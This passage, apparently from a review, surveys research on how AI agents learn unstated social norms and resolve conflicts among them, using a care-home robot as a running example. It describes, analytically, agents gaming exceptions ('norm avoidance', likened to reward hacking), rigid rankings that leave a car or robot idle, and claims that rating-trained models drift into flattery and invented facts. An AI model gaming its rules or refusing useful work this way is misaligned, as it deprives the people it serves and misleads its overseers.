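Tan and Ong tested whether people draw such inferences, using 200 American participants and two short illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table while Casey watches. In the other, Avery drops paper in the street in front of Darcy. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after the violation, but their estimate rose again if the onlooker objected.

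The researchers compared three models, in which a norm changes what people want, changes what they do regardless of what they want, or does both. They set each model's probabilities from some participants' answers and used the model to predict other participants' answers. All three models' predictions correlated well with the real answers, at between 0.83 and 0.98. The "both" model had the best average, 0.939, but the runner-up had 0.931, and the "both" model was the worst of the three for the trays. A model with desires and no norms did equally well there. The study supports the general pattern of inference much better than it supports any one model.

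The experiment also provides little evidence about unfamiliar norms, because many participants were already certain that people should return trays or not litter before anyone in the story acted. Tan and Ong recommend repeating it in a more alien setting.

### Sixty-eight candidate rules

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a machine that learns in this way. Their simulated agents eat apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt. Three experienced agents follow five norms, such as keeping away from apples on other agents' land, and cleaning the river if one has the role of cleaner and the water is more than 30% dirty. A fourth agent starts with 68 candidate norms, including the five real ones, and updates its belief in each after every step:

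$$P_{t+1}(\nu)\propto\pi(a\mid h,s,\nu)\,P_t(\nu)$$

Here $\nu$ is a candidate norm, $a$ is what the other agents just did, $s$ is the current state and $h$ is what happened before. The term $\pi$ is the probability that the others would do $a$ if they were following $\nu$. The learner calculates this probability by planning from their point of view, so behaviour that would be wasteful without the norm counts as evidence for it. To keep the problem manageable, the learner assumes that the others already know the norms for certain.

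After 300 steps, the learner had accepted an average of 83% of the real norms, meaning that it gave each of them a probability of at least 0.95. Earlier methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error needed millions of steps. But on average, only 32% of the norms the learner accepted were real. These averages imply that it accepted about thirteen norms, of which four were real.

Some of the extra rules arose by coincidence, because the experienced agents kept the river clean. The learner never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, so it concluded that moving was forbidden at those times. Other extra rules arose because they made nearly the same predictions as another rule, as with a rule about a river that is 40% dirty and one about a river that is 30% dirty. The learner updated each rule separately, so accepting one did not lower its confidence in the other. In the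 care home, a robot might correctly infer that nobody may use the lift during a fire drill, but also wrongly infer that nobody may use it on the first Monday of the month, when the drills happen.

The learner made the opposite mistake about a norm that was hard to follow. One agent had to pay the cleaner in apples but often failed to catch up with the cleaner in time. The learner took these failures as evidence that there was no such duty, and its final belief that the duty existed averaged 0.4. A robot that watched an understaffed night shift might similarly conclude that nobody has to answer call bells promptly.

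Oldenburg and Tan also replaced old agents with new ones that had to learn from the survivors. A prohibition on taking too many apples passed down the generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600 steps. Fewer agents had each duty, so there was less to observe, and agents that were still unsure kept dropping a duty halfway through.

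Three learners that started without any norms still came to agree on some, many of them pointless. The agents did not punish each other in these experiments, because the researchers had given them a built-in motive to comply with whatever they believed the norms to be. A home with several robots built this way might therefore end up with rules that no person ever had.

The method's speed depends on the learner starting with a full view of its world, an accurate model of it, and a list of candidate norms that includes every real one. Nobody could write such a list for a care home. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models could supply the candidates. How well this works would depend on how well the models find hidden norms.

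### Fifty hidden norms in a café

*NormGym*, published in November 2026, directly tests whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar norm by taking part. Li and colleagues place a newcomer in a simulated café, drawn as a grid, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It must also obey a norm that nobody has described to it. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears on that agent for one step.

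The 50 norms are all arbitrary and fall into four families:

- **Access:** for example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- **Procedure:** for example, nobody may move on two turns in a row.
- **Coordination:** for example, the queue at the counter must zigzag.
- **Allocation:** for example, people in orange shirts must sit at the top left.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, and at each step it records its best guess. It then uses its final guess in new episodes, three in the same café and three in a different place such as a bank or library. It succeeds only if it finishes both errands without any violation. The researchers designed the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm, and a program that ignored norms never succeeded.

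The table gives the percentage of successes in the café:

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| People, best attempt per norm | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 |

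Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. In unfamiliar places, Opus 5 still succeeded 51.3% of the time, so what it had learned did not depend on the café's floor plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm. It could usually follow a norm it knew, so its main difficulty was finding the norm.

The human figure is a poor guide to how well the average person would do, because Li and colleagues counted only the best person's result on each norm. They did this to check that the tasks were solvable. Fifty people tried two norms each, from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. If each person had only a 41% chance of success, the best of four would still succeed 88% of the time. The average person might have done worse than Opus 5, but we can't tell from this study. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests,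 so the models' scores probably understate what the best current systems can do.

Learning by trial and error alone went badly. The researchers trained neural networks for a million steps on each norm, giving them 10 points for each errand and taking away 20 for each violation. The networks nearly always finished their errands in the café when violations and collisions carried no penalty, but with the penalties they scored no more than 16% on the errands and spent over half their steps waiting. The medicine robot could likewise avoid most complaints by never leaving its charger, but it would then break rule 1 every night.

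### Learning from one's own mistakes

The language models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although violations and penalties continued. A model's guess improved most after it broke the norm itself, less after it saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after it saw agents comply.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this belief from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. Every violation in *NormGym* draws a penalty, so any one of those moves was enough to refute the belief. The model dropped it only after it received a penalty itself. By contrast, most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

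This would be a serious weakness in a care home, where each mistake a machine learns from might wake a resident. But the design of the test may partly explain it. According to the prompts that Li and colleagues published, a model gets a written message when it incurs a penalty, and its memory keeps up to five of its own older penalties. Another agent's penalty appears only as a red cross in a single picture. The memory lists where the other agents stood, but not which of them had crosses. The models might learn more from other agents' penalties if their memory included them, which would be easy to test.

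The models also tended to infer too many rules. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the rules in each model's final guess. Of Opus 5's rules, 43% were spurious, meaning neither part of the norm nor implied by it, and another 29% just repeated the instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added an exit route and some no-go areas that nobody enforced. Oldenburg and Tan's learner had the same fault. Inferring extra rules often does no harm in *NormGym*, where a newcomer can obey an imaginary rule and still pass. In the care home, though, obeying a dozen imaginary rules might keep the robot from ever reaching room 7.

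### Training for norms in general

A model might learn to find new norms by practising on others. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the remaining 17. They trained separate versions for each family of norms, so the test norms always resembled the ones used in training.

Before training, the model never succeeded. The best training combined choosing permitted actions with judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and it raised the success rate to 13.7% (seven of 51 attempts, with 17 norms tested three times each). The model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from about 53% to 84%, so it had learned the exercises, but it did not carry this over to the full task and still hardly revised its guesses after watching others. These results are weak evidence about what training could do for a large model, because they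 come from one training method and a very small model.

### Adding a normative module

Another approach is to give the machine a separate module for norms. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, gave one to language-model agents playing a fruit-harvesting game. The game has one or more "institutions" that announce which kinds of harvesting are acceptable, and the other players may follow one and ignore the rest. The module has to work out from what they do which institution the group treats as authoritative, then weigh each possible action by the sanctions it would probably draw.

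A care home might have a faded list of rules by the lift and a newer one from the manager in the staff room. A newcomer who sees everyone ignore the list by the lift should ignore it too. Agents with the module identified the authoritative institution faster than agents without it, and they were better at ignoring an institution that nobody followed. Choosing which institution to follow is easier than learning the lounge rule, because someone has already stated the right answer.

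In *Reading the Room* (October 2026), Wynn and colleagues tested modules on unannounced norms. A newcomer and two established agents discuss hard multiple-choice questions over three rounds. The established agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message obeyed a hidden norm, and otherwise answer "No response." The 48 norms concern the form of a message. For example, a message might have to include a lightning-bolt emoji, begin with the invented word "gramblix", or use "drendal" in place of "and". The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more and more over 50 questions.

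A newcomer that had only a memory of past discussions rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a module that rewrites the newcomer's draft before it goes out, and compared four designs:

- **Direct Edit** rewrites the draft to match the patterns in past conversations, without ever stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first describes the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit.
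- **Contrastive** looks for differences between messages that followed the norm and messages that met with refusal.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps a record of what each established agent seems to believe the norm is.

Direct Edit did best, with an average of 61%. Infer + Edit, which wrote the rule down and then applied it, depended heavily on the underlying model. It followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If a weak model describes the rule wrongly, every later edit repeats the mistake.

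Some failures probably came from difficulty following a norm rather than learning it. Messages complied with norms requiring an exact number of some word only 17% of the time, compared with 61% for norms requiring an added symbol or fixed phrase. For example, a model may detect that every message contains the word "true" but still fail to use it exactly twice.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that models need some explicit structure for reasoning about norms. But the newcomer with only a memory also had less guidance. It was told to re-establish dialogue if the others would not engage, but not that there might be a norm. The models in *NormGym* also had no separate module, but they were told to work out the group's norm, and Opus 5 succeeded more than half the time. A strong model may therefore need only a prompt to look for a norm, which a robot's makers could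 easily supply.

### Copying habits along with the norm

The researchers then gave individual established agents habits that nobody enforced. When the norm was to include a lightning bolt, for example, the conversations might also contain star symbols, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". A competent newcomer would adopt the lightning bolt and leave out the rest.

The modules mostly copied everything. Those that followed the norm more often also copied more of the habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the Theory of Mind module wrote that every response must contain the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish". That module and the Contrastive module, which both attend to sanctions, copied somewhat less than the others.

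Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary actions over-imitation. Children do it too, often because they take an adult's odd action to be a norm. But Wynn and colleagues note that preschoolers in a 2016 study copied pointless actions less when they lost something by it. To test whether models would also copy less, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents wordy habits, such as opening with a sonnet. They told the newcomer and its module about the limit. Both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply, and with Gemma 4 31B they fell by more than half. The researchers infer that the modules kept copying, because the drop was largest for those that had copied most before.

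### Why the two tests disagree

*NormGym* found much less confusion of this kind. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents a shared but irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move or using the same door. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight, and it never named the habit as the norm. This test was harder in one respect, because a habit that all the other agents share looks more like a norm than one agent's quirk does.

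In other respects it was easier. The model had already mastered all eight norms, and none came from the coordination family, where it had done worst. A red cross also shows which agent broke the norm and on which move, whereas "No response." could be an objection to anything in a message of up to 200 words.

The tests also measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit. In *NormGym*, a newcomer that copied a habit would usually still pass if it finished its errands and broke no norm. The best evidence there that the newcomer didn't mistake habits for norms is its stated beliefs, but on one of the two norms where it did worse, it took the other agents' pauses for rules about queueing and right of way.

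The instructions probably matter too. Direct Edit's prompt contains an instruction to make a message consistent with the patterns in past conversations. A module that adds the star and the lightning bolt is following that instruction, so its copying shows little about whether it could tell a norm from a habit. The Theory of Mind prompt is a fairer test because its instruction is to look for what appears in every established agent's messages but not in the newcomer's. That module also listed individual habits as rules.

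The debate study also ran its modules on small or mid-sized models, which are much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. This could explain a good deal, but the better norm-followers in the debate study copied more, so greater ability did not make their copying more selective. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributes. To find out, researchers could run GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate, with instructions to adopt only what the group enforces, and count the habits it copies. They could also add irrelevant habits to the *NormGym* norms that GPT-5.6 Sol only sometimes solves.

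Neither test gave the newcomer a good way to ask about norms. In *NormGym* it could only move or wait, and in the debate a question that broke the hidden norm would have received "No response." A new care assistant who was unsure about the lounge would ask a colleague, and the robot could do the same. It would first have to suspect that there was something to ask about, and the probability calculated for the lounge can help with that. At 0.84, the robot has good reason to check with the night nurse before it goes in.

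## How a machine should act when norms conflict with each other or with its task

A robot that knows every norm in the home may still be unable to follow them all. Suppose it reaches the last bedside on its round at five to nine and finds the resident asleep. It has three options, and each breaks one of its rules. The penalties below are invented, though a designer might base real ones on how strongly the staff insist on each rule.

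| Option | Rule it breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave without visiting | Rule 1 (visit before nine) | 10 |
| Visit and announce it | Rule 4 (no noise near a sleeper) | 3 |
| Visit silently | Rule 2 (announce visits) | 2 |

### Limits, costs and rankings

If the robot's makers treat norms as hard limits, the robot may not take any action that breaks a rule, which here excludes all three options. It would presumably stand still until nine and so break rule 1, the most serious of the three to break, even though nobody decided that it should.

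If they treat violations as costs, the robot chooses the silent visit, because 2 is the smallest number in the table.

They could also rank the rules, so that no number of violations of a lower rule outweighs one violation of a higher rule. Since each option breaks exactly one rule, the robot will break whichever rule is at the bottom. If that is rule 2, it visits silently. If it is rule 4, the robot announces the visit and probably wakes her. If it is rule 1, the robot leaves.

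A choice based on costs is easily reversed. Suppose a resident wakes to find a silent machine beside her bed, and the manager raises the cost of an unannounced visit from 2 to 3.5. The robot now speaks, because making a noise has a cost of only 3. The choice can also reverse without anyone changing a number. In an earlier example, speech at the bedside woke the sleeper with probability 0.6. If the programmer attaches the cost of 3 to waking her instead of to making a noise, the expected cost of speaking is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. That is less than the original cost of 2 for an unannounced visit, so the robot speaks.

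Hard limits are the easiest to check, because an inspector only has to confirm that the robot never takes a forbidden action. Alcaraz defends the idea behind them, arguing that ethics often balances moral values against an agent's own task, whereas a norm is an obligation that the agent may not violate just because the reward is large enough. Even when the limits rule out every action, the result can be useful, because it may show the makers that they forgot an exception. If they add that rule 2 does not apply near a sleeper, the robot can make the silent visit without breaking any rule.

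If each violation carries a penalty, a machine can always choose an action, and it can take the number of violations into account. As Alcaraz points out, many violations of minor norms can together be worse than one violation of a major norm. A robot that ranked its rules strictly, with rule 1 at the top, would wake everyone on the corridor to avoid missing a single visit.

A ranking requires only an order, which people may find easier to agree on than numbers. It also prevents success at the task from making up for broken norms. Schiehl (2023) tested this on agents that played Pac-Man. The agents first learned to minimise their penalties for breaking norms, and pursued their other goals only as far as that allowed.

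### Costs that grow with time

If breaking rule 1 carries a single penalty of 10, the robot has already incurred it once nine o'clock has passed, so a visit at five past nine is worth no more than no visit at all. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, avoid this by penalizing the robot for every step at which it sets a norm aside.

They write norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all future times", $\mathbf{F}$ "at some future time", $\mathbf{X}$ "at the next step" and $\mathbf{U}$ "until". Two of the robot's rules might become

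$$\text{Rule 1:}\ \ \neg\textit{late}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{visited}\qquad\qquad \text{Rule 4:}\ \ \mathbf{G}(\textit{sleeper near}\to\neg\textit{noise})$$

The first requires that it not become late until the resident has had her visit. The method then works as follows:

1. The designer gives each formula a weight, which represents the norm's importance.
2. A standard algorithm turns each formula into an automaton, a diagram of states that keeps track of how the norm stands. For rule 1, the states would be "due", "done" and "missed". A visit moves the automaton from "due" to "done". If nine o'clock comes first, it moves to "missed" and can never leave.
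3. At every step, the robot chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends one, that automaton stays where it is for the step, and the robot incurs the norm's weight as a cost.
4. The program joins the automata to the Markov decision process that describes the robot's world. Each state of the combined process contains both the situation and the standing of every norm.
5. The program looks for a policy that satisfies all the formulas, apart from the steps at which the robot pays to suspend them, and does so at the lowest expected cost.

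If $w_t$ is the total weight of the norms that the robot suspends at step $t$, the cost of a whole course of events is

$$\text{Viol}=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}w_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later violations count a little less and an endless series of them still has a finite total.

Suppose rule 1 has a weight of 10, each step lasts a minute and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Counted from nine o'clock, the total penalty is about 49 for a visit five minutes late and about 453 for a visit an hour late. The robot therefore still has a reason to hurry after missing the deadline.

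Violation costs settle conflicts among the norms, but the norms still take priority over the task. The program first restricts the robot to the actions with the lowest violation cost. Another program can then choose among those actions based on goals or rewards.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms. Keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and preventing injury to people 40,000. The robot made these choices:

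| Hazard | Choice | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but soon dries | Wait for it to dry | 2.97 | Vacuum it up | 200 |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn anyone | Vacuum it up and take the damage | 200 | Leave it for one step | at least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, with someone in the next room on the phone | Interrupt the call and leave the glass | 103.96 | Vacuum it up | 200 |

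The first two choices are sensible and hold over a wide range of weights. The third depends on the discount factor. The interruption accounts for only 3.96 of the 103.96. The other 100 comes from never having a clean room again, and equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $\gamma=0.99$. If $\gamma$ were 0.995, that part would be 200 and the total would be 203.98, so the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

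Because the norms are separate from the policy, the robot can also report which norm it suspended. The medicine robot, for example, could tell the night nurse that it had suspended rule 2 to keep rules 1 and 4. According to *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with only implicit norms cannot genuinely give such a report.

The method's main limitation is that it scales poorly with the number of norms. Four norms allow 16 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" at every step, and twenty allow more than a million. The designer also has to set all the weights and supply the exact probability of everything that might happen next. Neufeld et al. (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, criticise later work by Kasenberg and colleagues for also requiring a model of the environment, which nobody has for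 a care home.

### Filtering a trained agent's actions

An agent can learn its task by trial and error without any such model, and a separate program can then check what it does. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a supervisor of this kind around a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, the logic of rules with exceptions. At every step:

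1. The agent passes its situation and its possible actions to the supervisor, which translates them into facts.
2. The theorem prover derives what the norms require and forbid.
3. The supervisor removes the actions that would break a norm.
4. The agent takes whichever remaining action it expects to earn the most.
5. If no action remains, the supervisor gives each one a score, equal to the norms it complies with minus the norms it violates. The agent chooses among the actions with the highest score.

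The supervisor is a hard limit with a fallback. It was preferred to training with penalties because penalties do not guarantee good behaviour, and because even a small change in the norms would mean retraining the agent. With a supervisor, someone can edit the norms without changing the agent.

The fallback would not help much at the bedside. If the robot leaves, it breaks rule 1 but complies with rules 3 and 4. If it visits silently, it breaks rule 2 but complies with rules 1 and 4. If it announces the visit, it breaks rule 4 but complies with rules 1 and 2. Each option therefore scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the norms would not influence the result, and the robot would choose whichever option it expected to earn the most reward. To prevent this, the makers would have to add the exception for sleepers.

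Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze, eats pellets for 10 points each and tries to avoid two ghosts. After eating a special "power pellet", it can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers took an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts and made it "vegan", with a norm against eating any ghost, or "vegetarian", with a norm against eating the blue one. Each row covers 100 games:

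| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Vegan | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegetarian | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, plus a norm against dangerous places | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0 | 0.88 |

The vegan agent scored about 292 points less than the agent without norms. This is roughly what the forbidden ghosts were worth, since 1.7 ghosts at 200 points each come to 340. The filter apparently did not make the agent play worse in other ways.

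The last row shows how people can use the supervisor's records. The supervisor wrote a report whenever the agent had no compliant action. From these reports, the researchers found four places in the maze where Pac-Man could be trapped, and they added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near. Violations fell from one in a hundred games to none, and the agent won fewer games, but both changes could easily be due to chance.

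The reports also showed a weakness of filters that check one step at a time. In one case, Pac-Man ate a power pellet and a ghost in the same move. The ghost was not edible before the move, so the norm did not rule the move out. Similarly, the medicine robot might enter a room while every action was still permitted, then have no permitted action left when it reached the bed.

Other researchers have modified the supervisor. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses it during training to decide when to punish the agent, so that the agent can learn to avoid violations before the filter has to act. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds it, replacing the hard limit with constraints that a program may break for a penalty. The paper also forbids Pac-Man from standing still where an edible ghost could walk into him, because the collision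 would have the same result as eating the ghost on purpose.

These experiments contained hardly any conflict between norms. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledged that the game gave few opportunities for such conflict and planned to look for richer cases.

### A car that never leaves the garage

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, addressed these conflicts and found a problem with strict rankings. Suppose a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so the car will stay there however much its owner wants to go out.

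The medicine robot would behave the same way if rule 4 were at the top. Suppose its wheels have a one in a thousand chance of squeaking beside a sleeper on each visit. The robot can eliminate that risk by staying on its charger, so under a strict ranking it stays there, even though every resident then misses her medicine. With numerical penalties instead of a ranking, the expected penalty for squeaking is only 0.001 × 3 = 0.003 per visit, compared with 10 for each missed visit.

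A designer can also set costs that work like a ranking, with a weight of $b$ for the lowest norm, $b^2$ for the next and $b^3$ for the one above that. The researchers cite a 1983 result that, when $b$ is large enough, the option with the best weighted total is also the best option under the ranking. With $b=10$ and the order 1, 4, 2, a missed visit costs 1,000 and a noise costs 100, so the robot would accept nine noises to avoid one missed visit but would not accept eleven. With $b=100$, it would accept up to 99, which on a single evening may be as good as a strict ranking. By choosing $b$, the designer decides how closely the costs match a ranking.

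Neufeld and colleagues chose a modest $b$ of 10 so that a large improvement on a lower norm could justify a slight deterioration on a higher one. For each set of norms, they trained agents with each of 100 combinations of penalties. They then used $b$ to judge the trained agents and kept the combination whose agents had the best weighted total of compliance and game score.

The penalties apply to violations, which the researchers describe in temporal logic. They argue that no formula of this logic faithfully represents an obligation, and that the logic cannot accommodate conflicting norms by itself. But a formula can describe a violation of the obligation. For rule 2, that formula would be $\mathbf{F}(\textit{visit}\wedge\neg\textit{announce})$, a visit without an announcement at some point. Penalising violations works better than rewarding compliance, since an agent that earns points for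 every compliant step may prolong its task to collect more of them.

In the hardest test, one norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, while a less important one forbade eating ghosts at all. An agent that respected this order would eat exactly one ghost per game. Agents trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, came close. They averaged 1.03 ghosts per game and violated the more important norm in about 4% of games. Under the same penalties, agents trained with DQN, another common algorithm, averaged only 0.09 ghosts per game and won only 18% of their games. So a designer who chooses penalties carefully still has to check what the agent learned.

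The method also handled a contrary-to-duty obligation, the kind that caused problems for standard deontic logic. When an added norm required Pac-Man to give up a turn after eating a ghost, the PPO agents broke it about three times in a thousand games, and the DQN agents never broke it.

### Arguing about exceptions

In both approaches, someone has to supply the norms and their exceptions. Alcaraz tries to reduce this work with a system that uses models of the people concerned to generate arguments for and against applying a norm. In his view, a learning agent will do anything for a reward, so it needs an adviser.

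For the medicine robot, the advisers might be models of the pharmacist and the resident. The argument about rule 4 could go like this:

1. Rule 4 applies because a sleeper is near. If no other argument is available, it stands.
2. The pharmacist's model objects that the medicine is urgent. This defeats rule 4, so the robot may speak.
3. The resident's model replies that she has asked never to be woken for medicine. Nothing attacks this argument, so it stands. It defeats the pharmacist's objection and thereby restores rule 4.

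The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. If two arguments attack each other, a preference order among the people concerned can decide between them. If that order doesn't resolve the conflict, the program treats the norm as not in force and reports no violation. That default seems risky in a care home, because a deadlock between the pharmacist and the resident would leave the robot free to wake her.

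The program judges the state the agent reaches after acting, and the agent learns from these judgments. Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts exceptions from records of behaviour, so designers do not have to think of every exception, though they do have to supply the norms.

In his pipeline, the advisers discuss each norm separately and leave conflicts between norms to the learning agent. In the simplest version all norms count equally, so the three options at the bedside tie with one violation each. A designer who wants to break the tie must still choose between ranking the norms and giving them weights.

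The thesis also describes "norm avoidance", a problem that any system with exceptions may face. An agent games its norms, for example by creating the circumstances for an exception. Suppose the robot need not visit when its battery is flat. If making the round reduced its reward, the robot could learn to run down its battery by eight o'clock. It would break no rule, so a supervisor that checked each action would find no violation. Alcaraz likens this to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, and proposes ways to limit it in training. He does not accept that designers can solve the problem simply by writing norms more carefully, because conceptual mistakes have often gone unnoticed in computing.

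### The letter and the spirit of a norm

The robot with the flat battery follows the letter of its rules. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that no earlier proposal for machine ethics had considered how to capture it. They direct much of their criticism at purely data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning.

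Hard limits, penalties and rankings all depend on first judging whether an action breaks a norm, so none of them can correct a judgment that follows the norm's wording but misses its point. Suppose the resident at the bedside is unconscious, and the robot classifies her as asleep. Rule 4 then requires quiet, so the robot may leave her undisturbed when she needs help. This is even more likely if the manager has recently raised the penalty for noise. Rule 2 has a less serious version of the same problem, since the robot could satisfy it by announcing visits too quietly for anyone to hear.

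The makers could add an exception for unconscious residents and a minimum volume for announcements, but only after somebody had thought of these cases. It would be better to record what each rule is for and have the robot consider whether following it would serve that purpose. Rule 4, for example, exists so that residents can rest, and an unconscious person is not resting. Arnold and Scheutz recommend a similar approach that combines common-sense inference with learning from data. Language models can now supply a good deal of common sense, but the tests of everyday videos described earlier suggest that they often misjudge what a norm requires in a particular scene.

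But a robot that may break a rule whenever the rule's purpose seems to require it can justify almost anything. It might conclude that the medicine round is meant to keep residents comfortable, and that a resident who dislikes her pills is more comfortable without them. A safer design would have the robot ask for help when a rule seems to conflict with its purpose, rather than break the rule on its own judgement. At the unconscious resident's bedside, it could send the nurse a silent message, which none of its four rules forbids.

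This works only if the nurse sees the message. In *Extended Norms*, Arnold and Scheutz (2022) doubt that either learned preferences or explicit norms are enough for real encounters between people and robots. The case of the unconscious resident illustrates why, because the robot needs information that may be in neither its rules nor its training.

### Whether an optimiser can respond to norms at all

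Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, makes a more radical objection. It concerns any system whose every step is determined by maximising an objective, and its main target is language models trained on human ratings. The argument has four steps:

1. A system that norms govern must treat some boundaries as impossible to trade away at any price.
2. It must also be able to stop when such a boundary is under threat. The alarm that stops it has to work outside the process it interrupts. Otherwise a faulty process would have to diagnose its own faults, something would have to check that diagnosis, and so on without end.
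3. Training on human ratings compresses accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one score, and the system produces whatever scores highest.
4. Every boundary therefore has a price, and no alarm stands outside the maximisation. The system can imitate a response to norms but cannot have one.

If accuracy is worth 100 points to such a system, it will give up accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma argues that these trade-offs predictably lead to flattery, invented facts and unfaithful explanations, and that more training can hide these problems but not fix them.

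The argument is right about some machines, such as the earlier robot that broke rule 4 whenever a delivery was worth more than the sanction. For such a machine, any finite penalty can be too small. But the third step is flawed because it infers how a language model works from how developers train it. Training adjusts the network to raise a score, but the finished network ordinarily computes the probabilities of possible next words and picks one, and it need not calculate the score.

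Sarma relies on the same distinction to explain why people can respond to norms. Evolution selected human brains for reproductive success, but the resulting mechanisms do not calculate reproductive success from moment to moment. If a history of optimisation does not prevent a brain from responding to norms, it should not by itself prevent a network from doing so. The network might still lack anything like an alarm, but researchers would have to study it to find out.

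The failures don't settle the question either. People also flatter their superiors and talk themselves out of their principles. Sarma treats these as lapses by agents who could have done better, but treats similar behaviour in a machine as a sign that it lacks the capacity. Without independent evidence about what is inside people and machines, Sarma is assuming the conclusion.

Sarma argues that a ranking contains a hidden exchange rate between objectives, because at some threshold the system must stop improving on the first and turn to the second. This is true of relaxed rankings like the one with $b=10$, but a strict ranking has no such threshold, since a lower norm only decides between options that are equally good on the higher ones. A strict ranking does leave the car in the garage. But any boundary that nothing can outweigh creates the same difficulty for people and machines, because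 almost any useful action carries some risk of crossing it. Someone has to decide how much risk counts as a threat, and that decision looks much like setting an exchange rate.

The supervisor is a harder case for the argument because it meets both of Sarma's requirements for an alarm. It reacts to a conflict with a norm regardless of the reward the agent expects, and it blocks the action directly. Sarma dismisses external filters as management of an instrument and says that a genuine alarm must be part of the agent. Sarma also objects that no finite list of rules can cover every situation that a norm covers, which is close to the worry about the spirit of a norm. But an appendix leaves open whether a component that does not optimise could qualify when it works alongside one that does. On that reading, the argument rules out a robot that only maximises reward, but not the hybrid designs in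 this section.

Even with a perfect alarm, the robot would still have to decide what to do at the bedside. Sarma gives the example of a pilot who overrides the autopilot in a storm because the instruments contradict one another. The pilot still has to fly the aircraft. If the robot suspends everything at five to nine, the resident misses her medicine and the robot breaks rule 1.

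## Whether compliance should be secured inside the machine or by the group around it

A care home could require the makers of its robot to settle the robot's conduct before delivery, by writing down its norms, checking them for faults and proving that the design obeys them. Or it could rely on the people around the robot to correct it, just as a nurse who wakes a resident for no good reason will hear about it from a colleague and probably do better the next night. The case for settling conduct early is that some mistakes, such as an overdose, cannot be undone. The case for relying on the group is that norms change and no list of them is complete, so people will have to watch the robot, penalise it and revise its rules anyway.

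### Rules with exceptions

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out the first position as a five-stage process. Developers list what the robot can sense and do, write rules together with lawyers, ethicists and users, check the rules for faults, build them into the robot, and verify that the design obeys them. If a stage fails and nobody can repair it, the robot never goes into use, which they count as a good outcome. The rules, called SLEEC rules, cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule has a trigger, a response and often exceptions that begin with "unless".

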